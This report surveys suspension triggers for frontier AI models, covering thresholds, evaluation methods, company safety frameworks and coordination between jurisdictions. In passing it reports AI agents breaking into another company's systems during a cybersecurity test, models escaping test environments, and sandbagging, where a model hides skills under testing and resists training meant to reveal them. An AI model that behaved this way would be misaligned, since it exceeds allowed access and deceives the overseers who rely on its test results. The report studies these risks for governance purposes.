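# Conditions and triggers for suspending frontier AI deployment, and how jurisdictions coordinate them

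## What suspending an AI system means

Suspending an AI system means stopping its testing or use until someone shows that certain conditions are met. This report concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build these models and mostly run them on their own computers for customers who connect over the internet. Deployment means putting a model to use, either externally (by customers and the public) or internally (by the company that made it).

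The reasons for setting suspension rules in advance are practical. Without preset thresholds, decisions about safety measures tend to become ad hoc, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. Some hazards also take so long to prepare for that a company can't wait until the week of a launch to start considering them.

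### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build a model in stages that overlap and repeat. They first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pretraining, which takes a great deal of computing power, they adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts that data well. They then fine-tune the model by training it further on examples that people have written or graded, which turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that plans and carries out tasks by itself.

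A suspension at this stage means not starting a training run, or stopping one already under way. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026, that the company had postponed pretraining its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the weights better and to improve alignment, the match between what a model does and what its makers intend. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that no incident had prompted the delay.

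During and after training, staff and outside specialists test what the model can do and try to get past its safeguards. These tests can themselves do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

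Developers may use a model internally long before they release it to the public. Anthropic described its Mythos model as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and its staff reported a fourfold average gain in productivity from a preview version. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites both statements and argues for a different definition of internal deployment. Earlier writers counted only models that the developer alone can use. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can buy it too. This matters for suspension because, under the older definition, a rule on internal deployment would stop covering a model on the day it went on sale, although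 the company might still be using it to build the next one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, found that in most cases the term "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release.

A company can suspend internal use of a model without suspending its sale, and vice versa. Anthropic now keeps any model that advances the frontier out of research aimed at improving future models for 14 days after training. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which are filters that detect dangerous requests, improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said in October that the company had previously kept Mythos from release for four months.

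How much a stop achieves depends heavily on the stage at which it falls, and a long stop at one stage can evidently matter less than a short one at another. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates the effects of Anthropic's measures. In the group's model, the six-week delay to pretraining, with research continuing, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A 14-day wait before research use would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if developers kept it up throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress. Lifland calls the first figure a slight underestimate, and both come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty.

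*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* divides risk management into three stages: design and development, testing and deployment, and operation and monitoring. But it says that agents blur the lines between these stages, because tests before release predict agents' behaviour poorly. A rule that applies only before launch would miss any behaviour that first appears after release.

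### Restriction, withdrawal, recall and a general pause

A restriction leaves the model running but limits who may use it or for what. A withdrawal takes it off the market. A recall also requires the maker to get back or disable copies it has already supplied. If a model runs only on its maker's servers, customers hold no copies, so there is little to recall. Anyone can download the weights, or trained parameters, of an open-weight model, and the maker cannot switch those copies off. Nor can the maker rely on safeguards in those copies, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) makes this point about security. Suspending an open-weight model therefore has little effect unless it happens before release.

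A suspension responds to a finding about a particular model or an event involving it, whereas a general pause on AI development halts a whole class of work at every developer, regardless of any one model's test results. Ordinary usage is looser. For example, the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which one company delays one training run. That delay is not a general pause, and strictly speaking it is not a suspension either, because testing and deployment continued.

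Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause, calling a stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would instead let government block individual releases, training runs and internal deployments that present an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports giving government that power but also wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. They disagree about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks careful choices by developers and governments can make the risks very small. Lifland expects that to take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He also doubts that the current science of risk assessment can settle disputes over individual models. If he is right about risk assessment, suspension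 rules depend on measurements that are not yet reliable enough to support them.

### The six parts of a suspension rule

A trigger consists of an indicator (what someone measures or observes), a threshold (the value at which action is due) and the action itself. A working rule also needs someone to judge whether the evidence that the threshold has been crossed is good enough, someone with the authority to act on that evidence, and conditions for ending the suspension that everyone affected knows.

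The Carnegie Endowment's worked example is carefully drafted but still leaves much open. Its indicator is a model's ability to advise a malicious person on making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The threshold, or "tripwire", is advice good enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Past that point, the developer may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet those conditions should not deploy or even store the model until it can, so the example also specifies when a suspension can end.

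Showing that a model has crossed the tripwire is harder. The ideal experiment would test whether novices with the model succeed in building a weapon more often than a control group without it, but nobody can run that experiment responsibly. Developers therefore rely on easier substitute tests and can leave a buffer by acting when results suggest that the tripwire is near. The example is written for "a company or regulator" and does not specify which of them decides. Five months later, the Frontier Model Forum still listed how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold among its open problems.

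A hypothetical company in California sells a bank in Frankfurt and a shipbuilder in Busan access to a model. The company's rule on hacking might read as follows.

| Part | In the invented case |
|---|---|
| Indicator | How many of ten simulated company networks the model breaks into for testers who pose as customers |
| Threshold | Three networks |
| Standard of evidence | An outside laboratory repeats the result within five days |
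| Person who decides | The company's head of safety, within 24 hours of the laboratory's report; after that, a regulator |
| Action | The company cuts off all customers and all internal use, except for the team repairing the safeguards |
| Release condition | The same laboratory, given two weeks with the repaired model, gets it into no more than one network |

Suppose the company's own testers get the model to break into four networks on a Monday, and the laboratory repeats the result by Friday. The head of safety orders the stop on Saturday, and the bank and the shipbuilder lose access at the same time. Engineers rebuild the filters, the laboratory tries again for two weeks and gets into one network, and service resumes. Without a standard of evidence, the head of safety could keep asking for more tests while sales continued. The bank could not plan if there were no release condition, and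 the company could declare itself ready at any time.

Real holds are often vaguer than this. Amodei said that Anthropic could delay its pretraining further "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). That condition sets a date and leaves the decision to the company, but it includes no test that an outsider could check.

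Even a good suspension rule is harder to apply when jurisdictions set different triggers. Suppose the European authority suspends the model at three networks, the Korean authority does so at five, and California leaves the decision to the company. At a score of four, the bank loses access, the shipbuilder keeps it, and the company's engineers continue using the model to build its successor. The bank then buys access through its Seoul branch, which passes the answers on to Frankfurt. The bank is engaging in evasion, which means keeping a system in use by moving it, redefining it or reaching it from elsewhere so that a trigger does not apply.

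### How the idea developed, 2023 to 2026

The best-known early proposal was for a pause, and it gave few details of how the pause would work. In March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and asked governments to impose one if the laboratories would not. It did not say how to measure "more powerful", and Fortune (2023) noted that it did not explain how verification would work. More than 30,000 people signed the letter. No pause followed, and six months later Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

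If-then commitments spread among AI developers during 2023 and 2024. In such a commitment, a developer promises to have specified protections in place if a model has a specified capability, and to delay deployment or development where necessary to do so. People who expect the danger soon and people who doubt it will ever come can both support this, because it requires little until a model nears the specified capability. By September 2024, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each published a framework of roughly this kind. OpenAI's framework at that time allowed deployment only if a model's risk with safeguards in place scored "medium" or lower, and further development only if it scored "high" or lower.

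The Frontier AI Safety Commitments spread the approach across the industry. The British and South Korean governments announced them at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024. The 16 signatories included the large American developers, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, Zhipu.ai of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. The text, reproduced in the AGORA document archive as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is voluntary. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, defining the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each also agreed to explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of them, and set out what it would do if a model reached them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below a threshold, the company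 would not develop or deploy the model.

That last promise is stronger than anything the 2023 letter obtained, but the companies kept control of nearly every part of the rule. Each sets its own threshold and judges its own compliance, continuing to develop and deploy only if "they assess" that the remaining risk stays below the threshold. The only requirement on evidence is that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold. Companies should take advice from trusted actors, including, as appropriate, the government of the country where they have their headquarters. The invented Californian company would thus have a reason to consult the US government about its threshold, but no stated duty to consult the EU or South Korea. Governments began to address this gap at the same summit, where 27 nations agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, according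 to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

Calls for a collective slowdown returned in 2026, some from inside the industry. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated slowdown or temporary pause (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for such a slowdown or pause. In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), to agree on a pacing framework among themselves.

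Two questions remain. The first is what makes a trigger usable, which depends on whether anyone can measure the indicator, establish that a model has crossed the threshold, and act while a suspension would still do some good. The second is whether sharing a trigger across borders changes behaviour. The bank and the shipbuilder might then lose access on the same day, with no branch office to turn to. Or each government might agree to the common threshold but still decide for itself when the test result arrives.

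## Choosing what to measure and where to set the threshold

A suspension rule needs a measurable indicator. The invented company in California counted how many simulated networks its model broke into. It could instead have used the amount of computing power used in training, the likelihood that the model would cause serious harm, or how well the model's filters held up against attack. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats training compute as a very rough proxy for a model's capabilities, and capabilities as a better but still imperfect proxy for risk. Compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to harm, and nobody can yet reliably estimate risk itself, which is what people care about.

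| Indicator | What it catches | What it misses | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very large training runs, even before they start | Strong models that need little compute | Low: records of computer use |
| Tested capability | Dangerous skills that testers thought to look for | Skills that testers failed to draw out or the model concealed | Low for a set of questions, high for expert teams and trials with volunteers |
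| Estimated risk | Likely and severe harms, whatever skill causes them | Routes to harm that nobody imagined | High, and competent analysts may differ by a factor of ten or more |
| State of safeguards | Weak filters and poorly protected weights | Methods of attack that nobody has tried yet | High, and testers must repeat the work as attacks change |

### Training compute and its substitutes

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to notify the government of models above 10²⁶ operations, until it was rescinded on January 20, 2025. California's frontier AI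 law of 2025, SB 53, uses 10²⁶ to define a frontier model. Crossing any of these thresholds brings duties but does not halt deployment. Koessler and colleagues think compute should be used this way, as a first filter to pick out models that need a closer look.

Even as a filter, the American figure now looks too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports this, citing a December post by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. According to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, the count includes the training that follows pretraining. A commenter there, Vladimir_Nesov, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, because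 Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models. The 10²⁶ threshold may therefore still cover the strongest models while missing others that advanced the frontier. The European threshold probably covers more of them, although Kaplan's statement gives no lower bound on the compute they used.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes less strict as training methods improve. Vladimir_Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 make each operation about three times as productive. If so, a model that once took 3 × 10²⁶ operations now takes 10²⁶, and another gain of that size would cut that to about 3 × 10²⁵. A legislature could lower the threshold every year, or let a regulator do so. California's legislature instead narrowed SB 53. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the sponsors responded to opponents' concerns by excluding models below the compute threshold and removing the Attorney General's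 power to adjust a definition by regulation.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Pretraining loss, which can also be expressed as perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower figure is better. It reflects better methods as well as more computing power, so it avoids the main fault of a compute threshold. Tenobrus of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called it "directionally much better than just compute" in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

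Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most serious is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general capability, against 149 for o3. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post by 凤凰网, observes that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. Each of these comparisons is between models from one company, which avoids the doubts that arise when companies measure loss on different text. Differences in how Anthropic ran the capability tests are a bigger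 worry.

Kaplan's other objections concern how developers would respond to a limit. They could easily change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. They could also shift effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example of gaming the limit. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives no probability to any text containing one, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but catching subtler tricks would require someone competent to read the training code and data. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss, provided that a reasonable third party adjudicates it, because developers could amend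 a flawed standard over time. They also warn that researchers would keep discovering better methods without using them, and that capabilities could jump when the limit was lifted.

Another option is to measure how a company uses its compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that developers disclose how they divide their compute, with an independent auditor checking the figures, and that the share spent on making models more capable be capped. In the paper's illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI-driven progress by a year. This indicator covers both reinforcement learning and pretraining, but it applies to the whole company, so a regulator could not use it to decide which model to suspend.

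### From a dangerous skill to a threshold

Nobody can responsibly test whether a model would help novices build a real weapon, so developers use a harmless imitation of the task. In one design that the Frontier Model Forum describes, novices attempt a simulation of the main steps with and without the model. The difference in their success rates is called the uplift, and the developer must act once it reaches a set threshold.

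Suppose 100 novices work with a web search alone and 20 succeed, while 28 of another 100 succeed with the model's help. The uplift is 8 percentage points, so the model seems to pass a 15-point threshold. But with so few people, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 20 points, and the true uplift could well be above the threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to read such a result. A developer may check whether the average is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of the interval is. If a rule doesn't specify which test applies, whoever wants the model released can choose. The paper recommends a larger trial when the interval overlaps the threshold. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to roughly 2 to 14 points, and the model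 passes both tests.

The comparison group matters just as much. If a developer measures uplift against the best model already available instead of against a web search, each new release could add 5 points without crossing a 15-point threshold. After six such releases, a novice's uplift over a web search would be 30 points. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope, especially for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw the earlier release that serves as the baseline.

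Trials with people are slow, so Raman and colleagues recommend starting with a benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers, and bringing in expert testers only if the score suggests danger. This saves money, but benchmarks become less useful as models approach the maximum score. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, in 2020. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so legitimate scores cannot rise much above 93%. A threshold of 85% would have singled out an unusual model in 2023, but two years later every leading model would have exceeded it, and the threshold could not have shown which was the more dangerous.

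### Safety margins and misleading scores

Developers have several reasons to act before a model reaches the level they fear. Test results are uncertain, models may improve between rounds of testing, and better safeguards take time to build. Users may also add tools or further training that the testers did not try. Raman and colleagues therefore advise setting thresholds where the increase in risk is "substantial", before it becomes severe. For a model whose weights the developer plans to release, they suggest a threshold around halfway to the level of a human expert.

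An early-warning level is a lower threshold with a milder consequence. The invented company stops its model at three networks out of ten, but it could treat one network as a warning, then bring in the outside laboratory and start work on stronger filters without cutting off any customer's access. Raman and colleagues want small increases in uplift to lead to more testing, because developers would have a reason not to build sensitive tests if every detectable uplift counted as intolerable.

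The most troublesome errors make a model look weaker than it is. To avoid them, testers have to elicit a capability by finding the instructions, tools and surrounding software that bring out the model's best performance. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on three benchmarks, in software engineering, hacking and AI research, because the same model does better when people optimise its tools and prompts. It calls the low-elicitation forecast conservative, which is fair for a prediction of progress, but relying on the low figure in a safety decision would be reckless because an attacker may put in more effort than the tester did. Further training can widen the gap between what a test shows and what a model can be made to do. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127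 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index, according to 凤凰网.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose the invented model detects that the ten networks are simulations and breaks into only two of them, although it could break into five real ones. The outside laboratory would repeat the test and also get two. Repetition reduces random error but not a bias that both tests share, so the company's standard of evidence would make a wrong result look better supported. Raman and colleagues want evaluators to check for sandbagging directly and to work with versions of the model that do not refuse dangerous requests. Extra training can sometimes reveal a hidden skill, but they caution that an advanced system might resist that training too.

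Making tests harder to recognise usually means making them more realistic, and by 2026 that had become risky. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A convincing test of hacking needs realistic targets, and the more closely it resembles the real internet, the more damage a model can do if containment fails. A low score from a closed and obviously artificial test is weak evidence of safety, since the model may recognise the test and hide a skill. A high score deserves more weight because skills are much harder to fake than to hide.

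Kaplan proposes tracking three things alongside pretraining loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is especially hard for outsiders to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had unusually good access and could publish their main conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained uncertain how to combine it. A government could not safely tie an automatic stop to such a measurement.

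### How much risk is too much

A capability threshold needs a reason for being set where it is. Koessler and colleagues would provide one by first defining a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, the limit might be that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries already use risk thresholds. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

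Risk thresholds let regulators compare the risks of hacking and biological weapons in the same units, such as expected deaths, so that one does not accidentally get far stricter treatment than the other. They also make it harder for a company to see its risk estimate first and then decide that the risk is acceptable. And they don't prescribe particular safeguards, which might soon be obsolete.

The main objection is that the estimates are poor. There have been few past disasters to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack and how. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a scenario into stages and giving each to a different assessor, so that no single person can steer the result. Even with perfect estimates,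 people would have to agree on what is acceptable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the accepted likelihood ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year across industries and countries.

An invented example shows how much depends on the estimate. A regulator sets the limit at one expected death per year from releasing a model. Analysts consider one scenario, an attack that would kill 10,000 people, and estimate that

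- five groups a year will attempt it;
- 1% of them will get past the model's safeguards;
- the model's help will raise such a group's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, or 0.001.

The added probability of an attack is 5 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00005 per year, or one in 20,000. Multiplied by 10,000 deaths, that gives 0.5 expected deaths per year, which is below the limit, so the release goes ahead. A second team agrees on everything except the safeguards, which it thinks 10% of the groups will get past. That raises the probability tenfold to one in 2,000 and the expected deaths to 5, so the regulator must stop the release. It must do so even though nobody has found a new capability in the model and there is hardly any data on what share of groups would get past the safeguards.

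The same arithmetic can set a capability threshold. To stay within one expected death, the model may raise a group's chance of success by at most 0.2 percentage points if 1% of groups get past the safeguards, and by at most 0.02 points if 10% do. No trial with a few hundred novices could detect either difference. Developers must therefore translate the limit into a testable task, such as completing a particular laboratory step, which requires further judgment.

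For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They propose that companies define an acceptable level of risk, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those. A company whose risk estimate exceeds the limit might also have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. This approach seems right as long as a disagreement like the one above can reverse the result. Estimating risk is still useful even when the final number isn't, because the regulator learns which assumption to investigate.

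The example also shows the trouble with using the state of safeguards as an indicator in its own right. One newly discovered way around the filters can suddenly turn 1% into 10%. But strong filters can also make a capable model safe to sell, so a threshold that ignores them may stop a model for no good reason. Raman and colleagues considered virtually all safeguards of early 2025 unreliable and wanted some thresholds to disregard them. Disregarding safeguards is plainly right for open-weight models, because users can remove them. It is more debatable for models on their makers' own servers, where the maker can repair a filter or cut off access. For these models, a rule could give credit for safeguards as long as testers keep attacking them after release.

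Raman and colleagues define intolerable harm more broadly, including severe harm to public safety and human rights, inequality, economic loss and unwelcome changes in values and social norms. They aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. For weapons, they propose setting the threshold where a model is substantially more useful to a malicious user than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals. That threshold could become a suspension trigger, but a change in social norms probably could not, since it may take years to appear and have many causes. They partly acknowledge this, as they expect dangers such as misinformation to lead to limits on particular uses more often than to a complete halt to development.

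### False alarms, missed dangers and the wording of the line

Lowering a threshold catches more dangerous models but produces more false alarms. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the policymaker's version of this problem as an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench rules that don't work and waiting may leave society exposed. Where to set the threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose an unnecessary suspension costs $50 million and a missed danger costs $10 billion. Suspending then has the lower expected cost whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 50 ÷ (50 + 10,000), or about 0.5%.

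If the company expected to pay for only $500 million of the damage, its own break-even point would be 50 ÷ (50 + 500), or about 9%. When the chance of danger was between 0.5% and 9%, an honest company acting in its own interest would keep selling a model that the public would want stopped, which is a strong argument for letting somebody else set the threshold. In a survey of experts cited by Raman and colleagues, between 51% and 78% favoured thresholds set by third parties, and almost 97% thought an immediate halt at a threshold was technically feasible. But a regulator that stopped models at a 0.5% chance of danger would be wrong about 199 times in 200 for models near that level, and companies and customers might stop taking its orders seriously. Short suspensions with quick retesting would make such errors easier to bear.

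A threshold can also be either a precise line, such as 10²⁶ operations or three networks, or a broad standard, such as "unacceptable risk". Companies can plan around a precise line, and outsiders can tell when someone has crossed it, but it goes out of date and a developer can stay just below it. A broad standard can cover a danger that nobody foresaw, but people will argue over how it applies to every case. Raman and colleagues suggest a sensible minimum for any threshold: evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on the same model. The two teams of analysts show that "unacceptable risk" does not currently meet that minimum.

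The EU uses both approaches to select models. Besides the 10²⁵ threshold, the AI Act lists broader criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk, including its size, its training data, the kinds of input and output it handles, and how many businesses and people use it. A suspension rule could similarly combine a precise capability threshold for a fast, temporary stop with a broader standard for dangers that nobody had designed a test for. In an emergency, a regulator would have to rely mainly on the precise threshold, because it cannot settle an argument about acceptable risk in the 24 hours that the invented company gives its head of safety.

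## How AI companies' own rules hold back a model

Most decisions to hold back a frontier model still fall to the company that made it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for these decisions. None of the three frameworks automatically stops a model that reaches a certain test score. Staff interpret the scores and senior people then decide, so it matters who those people are and whether the framework obliges them to hold the model back.

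### From test result to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, small gains from one model to the next still add up. A model is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could do all the engineering itself through connected equipment. A High model needs strong safeguards before release. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level.

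OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with a preset score indicating that the model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group weighs all the evidence and may ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies. It then reads a second report, on safeguards, and recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

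Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new ones. A third covers AI systems with enough access and skill to sabotage important work, and the fourth covers the automation of research. For each, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do by itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to meeting the industry recommendations alone. At the threshold for new weapons, the company plans to extend its existing protections to more uses. The industry recommendation is much more demanding and calls for a strong argument that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by misusing or stealing the model.

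Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release plans go ahead. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

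Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further protections. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, no model can be broadly deployed until an internal governance body approves a safety case. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Google (2026) says its Launch Review forum approves model releases. Requiring approval puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release the model, but the people who judge that proof also work for Google. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, is favorable to the latest update overall but calls its new governance section thin and notes that external accountability is limited.

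The table compares what the three frameworks require after the same finding. Anthropic could still choose to stop in every case.

| Finding | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself | No required stop, because the policy has no threshold for hacking | Development halts until OpenAI specifies Critical-level safeguards; release waits until they are adequate | Broad release waits for an approved safety case |
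| The model can make a new biological weapon through connected laboratory equipment | Release may proceed with existing protections, extended to more uses | As above | As above |
| The model can do all the company's AI research, and careless rivals are close behind | No required stop | As above | As above |
| The model can do all the company's AI research, and no rival is close | Development and release wait for a strong safety argument | As above | As above |

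Companies can set different thresholds for the same risk. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is whether, for several months, a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's research threshold can apply once the rate of progress doubles, if automation plausibly explains much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency together normally improve ninefold in a year, and doubling the rate makes that 81-fold. A company whose rate of progress had tripled would probably have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not met this OpenAI test. Anthropic's threshold would therefore apply sooner, but only OpenAI calls for a halt when its threshold is reached.

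METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with such policies. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and the first policy followed that September. METR notes that developers intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties, but this intention gives no outsider the power to stop a release. It also notes that they might update their policies as they learned more about the risks. The comparison uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the company's largest revision.

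### A Critical finding in practice

OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold, Critical, for the first time in August 2026. After testing Astra, a model then in development, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. It announced this on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet a new set of security controls, while other work on the model continued.

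That may not have broken the rule. "Cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that the model is Critical, and the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which the company could argue it did by adopting the new controls. Either way, the promise to halt guaranteed little, because OpenAI had not specified in advance what would satisfy a Critical standard. In 2025, it said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as future work.

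OpenAI did accept substantial delays, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is closer to a working trigger than the Critical clause is, because it sets a deadline and makes pausing the default when the evidence remains unclear.

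On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI had restarted the large run four days earlier. When testers tried to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test from the Hugging Face incident, with forbidden targets as bait. Without its usual safeguards, the older model tried to reach them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. These are large improvements, although a model that recognises bait may behave better in a test than elsewhere. OpenAI's *Safety overview* later announced Astra's broad release. The company had planned to restrict use at first by limiting advanced hacking work to a small group of testers.

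A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards specified no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Astra's release supports that objection, because outsiders could see that 91.5% was better than 59% but had no published passing score to compare the 91.5% with.

### Clauses about rivals

A company that holds back a model while a competitor sells an equally dangerous one may lose customers without making anyone much safer. OpenAI's framework therefore lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

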